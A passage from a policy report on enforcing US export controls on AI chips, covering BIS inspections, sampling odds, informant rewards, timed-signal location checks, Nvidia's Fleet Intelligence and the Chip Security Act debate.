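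It would be hard to make foreign resellers keep the register up to date without help from their governments. Congress may not require a register anyway. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows Commerce to keep such records but doesn't require it.

Owners can also lie, so someone has to check the entries. The least intrusive way is to pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts, but smugglers can forge all of these. Avellar and Grunewald also think tracing would work mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, because investigators would struggle to get records from foreign resellers. Inspecting the chips in person is a better test.

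### The visits BIS already makes

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, explains how they work. A specialist picks a shipment using shipping records, licences and intelligence, then notifies the foreign government or the company that a check is coming. An officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, visits the site and looks for the goods. The specialist recommends one of three ratings, which a supervisor must approve:

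- Favourable: the buyer is complying.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a violation.
- Unverified: the officer could not get in, or could not find the company or the goods.

The audit covered 676 checks over two years under the controls on Russia and Belarus. BIS rated 38 unfavourable and 94, about one in seven, unverified, meaning that officers failed to complete them. Specialists also chose shipments inconsistently. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the official guide to picking high-risk shipments. One searched the previous 12 months of shipments, while another went back as far as five years.

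According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,440 the year before. All but 54 of the 2025 checks took place after shipment. BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a 2025 law that requires annual reports to congressional committees, but these separate out checks involving blacklisted companies rather than checks on AI chips.

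In June, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published an audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS selected 174 exports for checks there in fiscal 2024, about one in every 10,000. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because most of the exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection.

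The audit's findings on follow-up are more worrying. Of the 642 checks BIS approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. The goods in those 23 were worth $1.75 million, about the price of seven AI servers, so the lapses did not hide large-scale chip smuggling. But BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, and in 13 cases BIS had not put companies with bad check results on its watch list. BIS objected that checks are only one part of its enforcement, but accepted the recommendations.

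American officers also have no general right to enter foreign buildings. China must consent to each check and has made officers wait more than 100 days. In Southeast Asia, access depends on the host government and the company. Singaporean officers joined BIS at Megaspeed in June 2025, but the company blocked some other attempts to inspect shipments. BIS can punish a refusal by cutting off future exports. When it blacklisted 32 organisations in September 2025, its reasons included evasion of end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication.

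### How many chips to check

An inspector at a large data centre cannot examine every chip, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a fraction f of the chips is missing. The inspector draws a serial number at random from the register and asks to see that chip. The chance that it is there is 1 − f. After n draws, the chance that every chip was there is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

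P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Smaller losses are much harder to find.

| Share of chips missing | Chance of finding a gap with 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

The number of checks needed at a large site hardly depends on how many chips it holds, so 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. However, a sample that small can easily miss a 1% loss, which at a site with 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, enough to fill 125 eight-chip servers.

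The inspector must draw the sample of chips from the register rather than the racks, because a sample from the racks would never include a missing chip. The sample should also cover many servers. Smugglers often take whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one of them.

Many of the alleged diversions were far larger than 1%. Megaspeed's shortfall was about 37% of its known imports, so seven random checks across its whole stock would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. In the Super Micro case, more than half the chips were allegedly diverted. An inspector could detect diversion on that scale with only a few checks, provided the owner let the inspector in and had not prepared for the visit.

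### Advance notice, fakes and seals

The formula works only if the inspector sees the site in its normal state. An owner who knows the date can bring the missing chips back for the day, and then even checking every chip would find none missing. The owner could also borrow chips from another site, but would have to change their serial numbers. BIS makes both tricks easier by announcing its checks. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because it refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

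Inspections are also less reliable when inspectors mistake fakes for real chips. Suppose 5% of the chips are dummies and the inspector recognises one dummy in five. Each check then has a 1% chance of exposing the fraud, and 59 checks expose it only 45% of the time. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case did not work, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and to examine its labels for tampering. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

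Tamper-evident seals can save inspectors work on later visits. After checking a server, the inspector attaches a seal that nobody can open without visible damage, and records its unique markings. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the chips are probably still inside. The seal must also fasten the server to the rack or the building, or the owner could ship the whole server with the seal unbroken.

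Repairs would break some seals. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, plus other repairs. The owner would have to report each repair and have the server sealed again.

A camera can reveal a theft immediately, while a seal reveals it only when someone next checks the seal. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras for data centres, each in view of another so that an owner could not cover one without being seen. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor could direct a live video tour, choosing which racks the staff open and asking them to hold up a code. An owner might still stage the room or substitute AI-generated video.

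Alternatively, BIS could pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate for inspection. Staff there would need secure storage and training to recognise a relabelled chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips, but that holds only if BIS requests very few chips from each owner. An owner with 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year. If BIS requested nine at random, it would have a 37% chance of discovering that 5% of the owner's chips were missing. It would need to request 59 to have a 95% chance. A handful of requests would be enough to catch a company that had sent most of its chips to China. Even then, a smuggler who could still get hold of the requested chip might meet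 the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours.

Inspections also miss places that inspectors do not know about. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency relied too heavily on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. People who work for or with smugglers may know of other places to inspect.

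### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward informants for telling BIS what they know. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and it was pending in the House in August, according to the law firm site whistleblower.law. It is not among the three chip acts reported to be in December's defence bill.

Under the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, Americans and foreigners could report violations anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to collect a reward. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. If new information led to a fine, the informant could receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The bill excludes people on US blacklists and federal employees doing their jobs. Compliance staff who learned of a violation through their work would usually have to report it internally and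 wait 120 days. An employer who punished an informant might have to reinstate them with double back pay.

*Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, supports the bill and argues that BIS often does not know when or where diversion happens. For example, the government learned that TSMC had made chips for Huawei only after TechInsights, a private research firm, examined a Huawei chip and alerted TSMC, which reported the violation. By then, millions of chips had reached China, according to Lawfare. The brief also notes that Singapore made its arrests in the $390 million server case after an anonymous tip. The tip shows that some people will report smuggling, but it came before any BIS reward existed, so it is weak evidence that rewards would produce more tips.

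The better evidence for rewarding informants comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards reports of financial misconduct. Its programme has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade and received reports from over 130 countries. But many chip smugglers are small foreign firms, which may be harder to fine than the large companies with American assets that the commission can often penalise.

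Informants are paid only from fines that the government collects. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $390 million sale could lead to a fine of up to $780 million and a reward of up to $234 million. If the violator is a Malaysian reseller with only $1 million that BIS can seize, the reward is at most $300,000. The bill therefore gives informants a much stronger incentive to expose a large server maker or distributor than a small front company.

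The programme in the Senate bill is also meant to reward information that leads to fines or forfeited property, but the bill calculates awards only from fines, so forfeitures appear to add nothing to an award. In BIS cases in fiscal 2025, courts ordered about $82 million in forfeitures and $84 million in criminal fines. The Treasury's existing reward programme covers export violations only if they are linked to money laundering or sanctions, and it pays nothing when BIS alone imposes the penalty.

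Tips still need investigating, and BIS's agents already have too many cases. IAPS replies that insiders would provide better leads, with context and documents. It also warns that BIS might pursue unjust fines if it could spend the proceeds freely, and recommends limiting the money to awards and the programme's costs. The Senate's version still lets BIS spend what is left after awards on general enforcement.

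### A chip's location and its user

An inspector could visit a Malaysian data centre and find every chip on the register, sealed and running, while the chips were training a model for a company in Beijing that sends data and instructions over the internet. The racks and serial numbers would look the same whoever was renting the machines.

To identify the users, an auditor needs the data centre's contracts, bills and records of which machines it assigned to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald explain how to calculate each customer's total:

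Computing used = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used × seconds × number of chips

At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A customer that rented 1,000 of them for 30 days and used 40% of their peak speed would perform about 10^24 operations. Customers can hide their totals by splitting the work among several cloud companies, so auditors would need to combine records from all of them. A Chinese company could also rent through a shell company, and the cloud provider would then have the same difficulty identifying the real customer as a chip seller has identifying the real buyer. Since 19 November 2026, whether a shipment of chips to the data centre needs a licence can depend on who rents the computing and how much they rent.

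## Verifying a chip's location with timed signals

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message over the internet and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, even though it needs no access to the owner's building or private data. With regular checks, BIS could learn within days that a chip was not where its owner said it was.

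### How the check works

Each chip needs a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores inside it. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

A check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
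3. The server notes how long the reply took and checks the signature with the public key.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number must be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise the owner could record a reply, leave a computer in Singapore to repeat it, and ship the chip to China. AI chips usually have no internet connection of their own, so an ordinary processor in the same machine relays the messages, but it must not be able to sign them.

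The calculation in the last step is:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Processing time is how long the chip takes to produce the signature. The rest is travel time, which the formula halves because the signal goes there and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip, and the round trip took 4 milliseconds, excluding processing time. If the signal travelled in fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away. At the full speed of light, the limit is 600 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. But it could be outside Singapore, for example in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km away.

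The server should subtract from the round-trip time only the shortest time in which any machine could produce the signature. Each extra millisecond it subtracts makes the chip's maximum possible distance, calculated at the speed of signals in fibre, 100 km too small. The server might then clear a chip that is across a border.

Choosing the signal speed is harder. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* mainly uses the speed of signals in fibre, because fibre carries most long-distance internet traffic. A radio or satellite link could be faster, though no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum. Ordinary connections are often too slow to pass a test based on that limit. After experimenting with real connection times, IAPS thought this stricter test might fail to clear nearby chips more than half the time.

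### Narrowing the area

A reply to one server places the chip inside a circle. A reply to a second server gives another circle, and the chip must be inside both. If a server in Kuala Lumpur measures 2 milliseconds of travel time for the chip in the example, the chip is within 200 km of that city, so it cannot be in Singapore. If the owner had registered it there, BIS could ask for an explanation.

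Slow networks make the circles much larger. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and it can wait in queues. IAPS traced data that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. The table applies the formula to other connection times in the IAPS report, without allowing for processing time.

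| Chip | Server | Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit at the speed of light | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Osaka | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | About 400 km |
| Shanghai | Osaka | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | About 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | Seoul | 356 ms | 35,600 km | 53,400 km | About 900 km |

IAPS concludes that the Tokyo chip is not in China, which is right if the signal travelled in fibre. If it travelled at the full speed of light, however, the circle around Osaka would reach Shanghai, and the measurement from Osaka could not rule out China. A server in Tokyo would probably solve the problem. The connection between Seoul and Shanghai is so slow that the maximum distance calculated from it exceeds the distance to the far side of the Earth, so an honest owner with a connection like that could not use the timing to prove where the chip is.

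Engineers can get tighter estimates by measuring how fast signals actually travel in each region. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical brief with the same title as the IAPS report, describes how to do this, drawing on interviews with seven professors. The landmark servers would first time signals to one another and plot a curve of the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements below it. They would then contact the chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply. Because about 5% of the measurements lie beyond the curve, the result is a statistical estimate rather than a physical limit.

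The brief cites research in Europe that achieved a median error of less than 100 km with 80 landmark servers. A study in the United States reached similar precision with 450. The researchers were locating ordinary computers on the internet, whereas AI chips sit behind data-centre firewalls that normally block the landmark servers' messages. The chips' owners would have to let those messages through.

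Whether an error of 100 km is acceptable depends on the country. Data centres in Singapore and southern Malaysia are so far from China that even a 500 km error would hardly matter. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so to rule out Qingdao, a server in Seoul would need a reply with a round-trip travel time under 6 milliseconds in fibre, or 4 at the speed of light. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, which reduces those limits to 1.3 and 0.9 milliseconds. Border areas would need more servers.

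A timing device inside the data centre would avoid internet delays. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, describes a trusted module that sends requests to the chips around it. In principle, a hundredth of a millisecond of travel time in fibre would place a chip within 1 km of the module, but small variations in processing time could matter more than the travel time. Someone would also have to make sure that the module was not moved along with the chips.

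A worldwide network of landmark servers would be cheap by the industry's standards. IAPS originally thought several dozen would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is about the price of 50 eight-chip AI servers. IAPS expects the software for the chips to cost less than $1 million to develop.

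### Why added delay makes a chip look farther away

An owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a longer route, which increases the round-trip time and enlarges the circle of possible locations. But an owner cannot use delay to make the chip look closer to a server than it is. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal takes at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back, and a chip in Shanghai cannot meet a 4-millisecond limit from a server in Singapore.

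IAPS suggests a maximum reply time for each location. A chip that replies within that time passes. If the reply is late, the chip might be in China, or in Malaysia on a congested network. The unsigned brief recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before treating a late reply as suspicious.

This protection is weaker when the servers try to work out a chip's exact location. Such calculations often assume that a longer delay means a greater distance, so an owner who delays some replies more than others can shift the estimate. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. BIS can often avoid this problem because it mainly needs to know whether a chip is outside China.

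The servers also have to be trustworthy. In another study cited by IAPS, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Servers in China would be easier to attack, and they aren't needed to check that a Malaysian chip is still in Malaysia.

### Stolen keys and silent chips

A valid signature proves only that someone used the chip's key. If a smuggler copied the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could send fast, valid replies while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart say the main security issue for this kind of location check is protecting the key.

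Nvidia's current chips may not protect their keys well enough to stop a smuggler from extracting them. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler would have. But each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. That would probably deter an ordinary reseller more than a government laboratory.

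Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it varies from chip to chip, so it can be used to identify each one. A landmark server can change the race by sending a different random number, so an old result can't be reused for a new check. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many random numbers before selling the chip.

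The researchers tested the idea on 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two random numbers. They stored eight of each ten runs and used the other two to try to identify the chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

Those are good results for a first test, but identifying one chip among 24 is much easier than identifying one among a million. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. Timing may be an even bigger obstacle, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If a smuggler could make the program run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide 2,900 km of fibre. Daily checks for five years would need about 1,800 random numbers, and at eight runs for each, the manufacturer would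 spend almost 12 hours recording each chip beforehand.

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. Most smuggled chips would probably never reply, because smugglers often move servers before anyone installs them, and a buyer in China has no reason to let the chips contact an American company's servers afterwards.

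That silence would still be useful if BIS had a register of chips and a deadline for connecting them. If a Malaysian company had to connect 64 servers by March and none had replied by April, BIS would know which site to inspect. Without a register, it would not know which chips should have replied. Spare and broken chips would not reply either, so honest owners would have to report them to avoid needless investigations.

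### Satellites, hidden trackers and remote locks

IAPS puts the usual error of satellite positioning at 3 to 100 metres, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 km for timed internet signals. But satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, and they are easy to fake. IAPS cites one group of researchers who built equipment for faking them for about $200, and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

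A receiver can authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. An owner near a border could use a rooftop antenna to receive these signals and supplement the timed check. This would establish the antenna's location, but the owner would still have to show that the chips were close to it.

Investigators can also hide trackers in shipments. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had done this with some servers they thought were at high risk of reaching China illegally. A battery-powered tracker works while the chips are switched off, when timed signals do not. However, it follows the crate or server instead of the chip, its battery eventually runs out, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. Trackers therefore suit investigations of particular shipments better than permanent monitoring of every chip.

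A remote lock would disable or slow a chip until it passed a location check. Printer makers already use regional locks on ink cartridges. A lock would make smuggled chips far less useful, whereas today a chip that never contacts a landmark server still works normally. False alarms would also become more serious, because a poor connection could shut down a lawful data centre if the lock relied on the strict speed-of-light test.

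Remote locks are also much further from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks hardware-based enforcement among the least mature ways to govern AI chips, and cites 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If chipmakers had started in late 2026, locks might have become common between about 2032 and 2035.

### What Nvidia and others have built

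As of early December 2026, the technologies were at very different stages.

| Technology | Status |
|---|---|
| Built-in keys that let a chip prove its identity | In current chips |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software | Available and generally optional, though Nvidia says it will require it for some foreign cloud companies |
| Timed location checks on AI chips | Prototypes, including one that Nvidia has demonstrated privately |
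| Fingerprints instead of keys | Tested on 24 chips |
| Chips that stop working in the wrong country | Proposed |

Companies already use timed signals to check where stored data is, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. There is less evidence for AI chips. Developers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100, using rented Google servers as landmarks, but Avellar and Grunewald call this version "rudimentary" and give no figure for its accuracy. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia as saying that a software version is "technically feasible to develop". Because Nvidia has resisted endorsing a tracking law, its statement is good evidence that it could build one, but not evidence of how well the software would withstand an attack.

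Nvidia had already built a similar feature by December 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The feature could indicate which country a chip was in, and customers could choose whether to install it. Avellar and Grunewald report that it relies on communication delays to servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia told Reuters that its new monitoring software would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features than older chips. PC Gamer reports that the company was looking at options for the older ones.

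Nvidia presented the software publicly as a way for data centres to monitor temperature, power use and faults. It said that customers would install the software themselves, that the software could read data but not change a chip's settings, and that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre chips. It can check a chip's identity daily or on request. Nvidia says the chip uses its built-in credentials to sign a description of its current state, and an Nvidia service compares that description with the expected values. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

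NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* suggests that operators set a machine's location themselves, by assigning it to a "compute zone" such as a data centre or a country. New machines have no zone until the operator assigns one. The guide describes no timed check of location, so an operator could apparently assign a machine in Shenzhen to a zone called Malaysia.

On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify "the identity and location" of their products for BIS audits. An auditor would have independent evidence of where a chip was if the software now includes the timed check that Nvidia demonstrated in 2025, but would have to trust the location reported by the operator if the software relies on compute zones.

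Nvidia made this claim when it announced an expanded export control programme. It said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the Commerce Department's new remote access rule worldwide.

The programme also changes Nvidia's management. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board, and Nvidia was considering outside candidates for the job. The chief security officer and a new vice president in charge of a national security team will report directly to the chief executive.

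When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, the programme covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. The new requirement should bring in cloud companies like Megaspeed, but a front company could still avoid it by claiming to be another kind of business or by never switching its servers on. Fleet Intelligence checks identity only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so a neocloud could install it on thousands of H100s without giving Nvidia any cryptographic proof of which chips they were.

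## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory tracking

Nvidia's tracking programme is voluntary, so the company can weaken or end it. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of tracking for advanced data-centre chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

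As of 9 December 2026, the bill was still awaiting final votes as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to include it. Scott gave his approval on 3 December, the day he led the public hearing with Huang, according to Faisal.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the law would work. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican behind the House bill, offered it for the defence bill on 28 June. Negotiators may have changed parts of it before December. They softened the Match Act, one of the other two chip measures, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

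### What Commerce would have to require

The June amendment covers products in categories 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" entries and anything equivalent, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It therefore excludes gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, even though its TPP is above 4,800. It also excludes ordinary processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. Manufacturers such as TSMC have no duties unless they also design the chips. Commerce would decide how to divide the duties among designers, sellers and owners.

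Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which means almost any reliable way to check whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names. The amendment lists three kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.
- Periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable. The American company must keep continuous control of the chips, including repairs and disposal.
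- Timed signals between the chip and a trusted server, using software or firmware.

Commerce could also accept other methods if they give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Commerce chooses the methods and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might let Microsoft attest to the chips in its own Malaysian data centre but require timed signals from a new Malaysian cloud company. It could also require only audits everywhere, in which case a chip could comply without ever reporting its location.

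The wording gives Commerce wide discretion to require less. The first rule has to rely on techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at enactment, so Commerce would have no duty to adopt a method that became feasible later. The rule also has to go only as far as Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so a department that disliked tracking could recommend light audits and require nothing more.

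Commerce can also decide whether companies must tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when someone has tampered with it, after a reasonable time for repairs. Suppose 64 servers in Kuala Lumpur stopped answering a landmark server. The company running the landmark server could keep that information to itself unless Commerce had required reporting, in which case BIS would hear about it after the repair period.

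Breaking the bill's rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could impose its usual penalties. Commerce could waive any requirement after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. It would have to find that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. Commerce itself would judge whether these demanding conditions were met. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but would not vote on the waiver.

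| Step | Deadline after enactment | If enacted in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department reports on the Chinese missile force's use of AI | 180 days, then yearly | June 2027 |
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
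| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years, then yearly for three years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Commerce would have about three months between the proposal and the final rule to read comments and make changes. The final rule and the requirement are due on the same day, so companies would have no time to prepare unless Commerce finished early or delayed compliance. The amendment also carries over the 2018 act's exemption from most administrative law, which would make it hard to sue Commerce for missing a deadline.

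### How the bill changed

The original House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), was stricter. It gave Commerce 180 days to require mechanisms that "implement location verification" on every covered chip. A July 2025 House draft already listed audits and company certifications as alternatives. By the end of August, Huizenga had moved the first deadline to one year in an amendment to the previous defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to none in March 2026.

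| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's recommendations support |
| Audits as an alternative to signals | Not listed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within 1 year | Left to Commerce |
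| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

Rehman, who compared the first two versions of the bill, assumes that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. Some changes also addressed practical objections. For example, chips in data centres kept offline for security cannot exchange timed signals with an outside server. The CAIS Action Fund points out that audits would suit such sites.

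Making reports optional may do more damage than the longer deadlines. The delay would end after a year, but BIS could keep missing failed checks for as long as the rule did not require reports.

### Whether the technology is ready

On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

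Foster has an interest in the bill, and he said Nvidia's staff never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But his account fits the rest of the evidence, because Nvidia had already built a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. It is also compatible with the association's doubts, because even if Nvidia's engineers are right that a chip could take part in location checks, nobody has yet shown that the checks work on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

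Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the test. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two unnamed sources who said Google tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. This suggests that tracking can work across a large network, though Google, unlike a smuggler, has no reason to deceive the tracking system.

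The association's objection applies more to the original bill than to the June amendment, which does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips and would let auditors do the checking. Audits are feasible and not new, but it is difficult to do enough of them with so few inspectors.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Critics also fear that tracking would create a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips.

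A timed check needs far less access than a backdoor. The chip signs a random number and returns it, without executing commands or revealing what it is computing. But unlike inspections and attestations, a timed check requires software that answers outside requests. That software gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect every data centre that installed it.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process. The June amendment offers less protection. It provides only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" cybersecurity. It does not ban either one, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

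Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The plan gives critics more reason to worry because it would come close to the remote locks that Nvidia says it will not build.

### China's reaction

China had already used the tracking proposals against Nvidia. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia could locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence.

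Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in shut-off would give hackers a permanent weakness to attack. He accepted optional software that customers control, and Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as software of this kind. Nvidia moved away from that position in November 2026, when it decided to require the software for foreign neoclouds, though the requirement still did not involve a shut-off.

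Within weeks of the summons, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The episode supports the critics, because a proposal alone had given Beijing an argument against American chips. But Beijing had other motives, so the tracking bill may have been more of a pretext than a cause. It wanted to help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders had taken offence when Lutnick said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips.

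In July 2026, China denounced the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The June amendment would also apply to chips in China, because it covers exports to every foreign country. Tencent might have to let auditors inspect its licensed H200s, or let the chips respond to a server that Commerce trusts.

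China could block the purchases. That would cost Nvidia little at first, since it already expected no data-centre revenue from China. Other retaliation, such as new limits on the rare earth magnets that many other industries need, could cost more.

### Foreign customers

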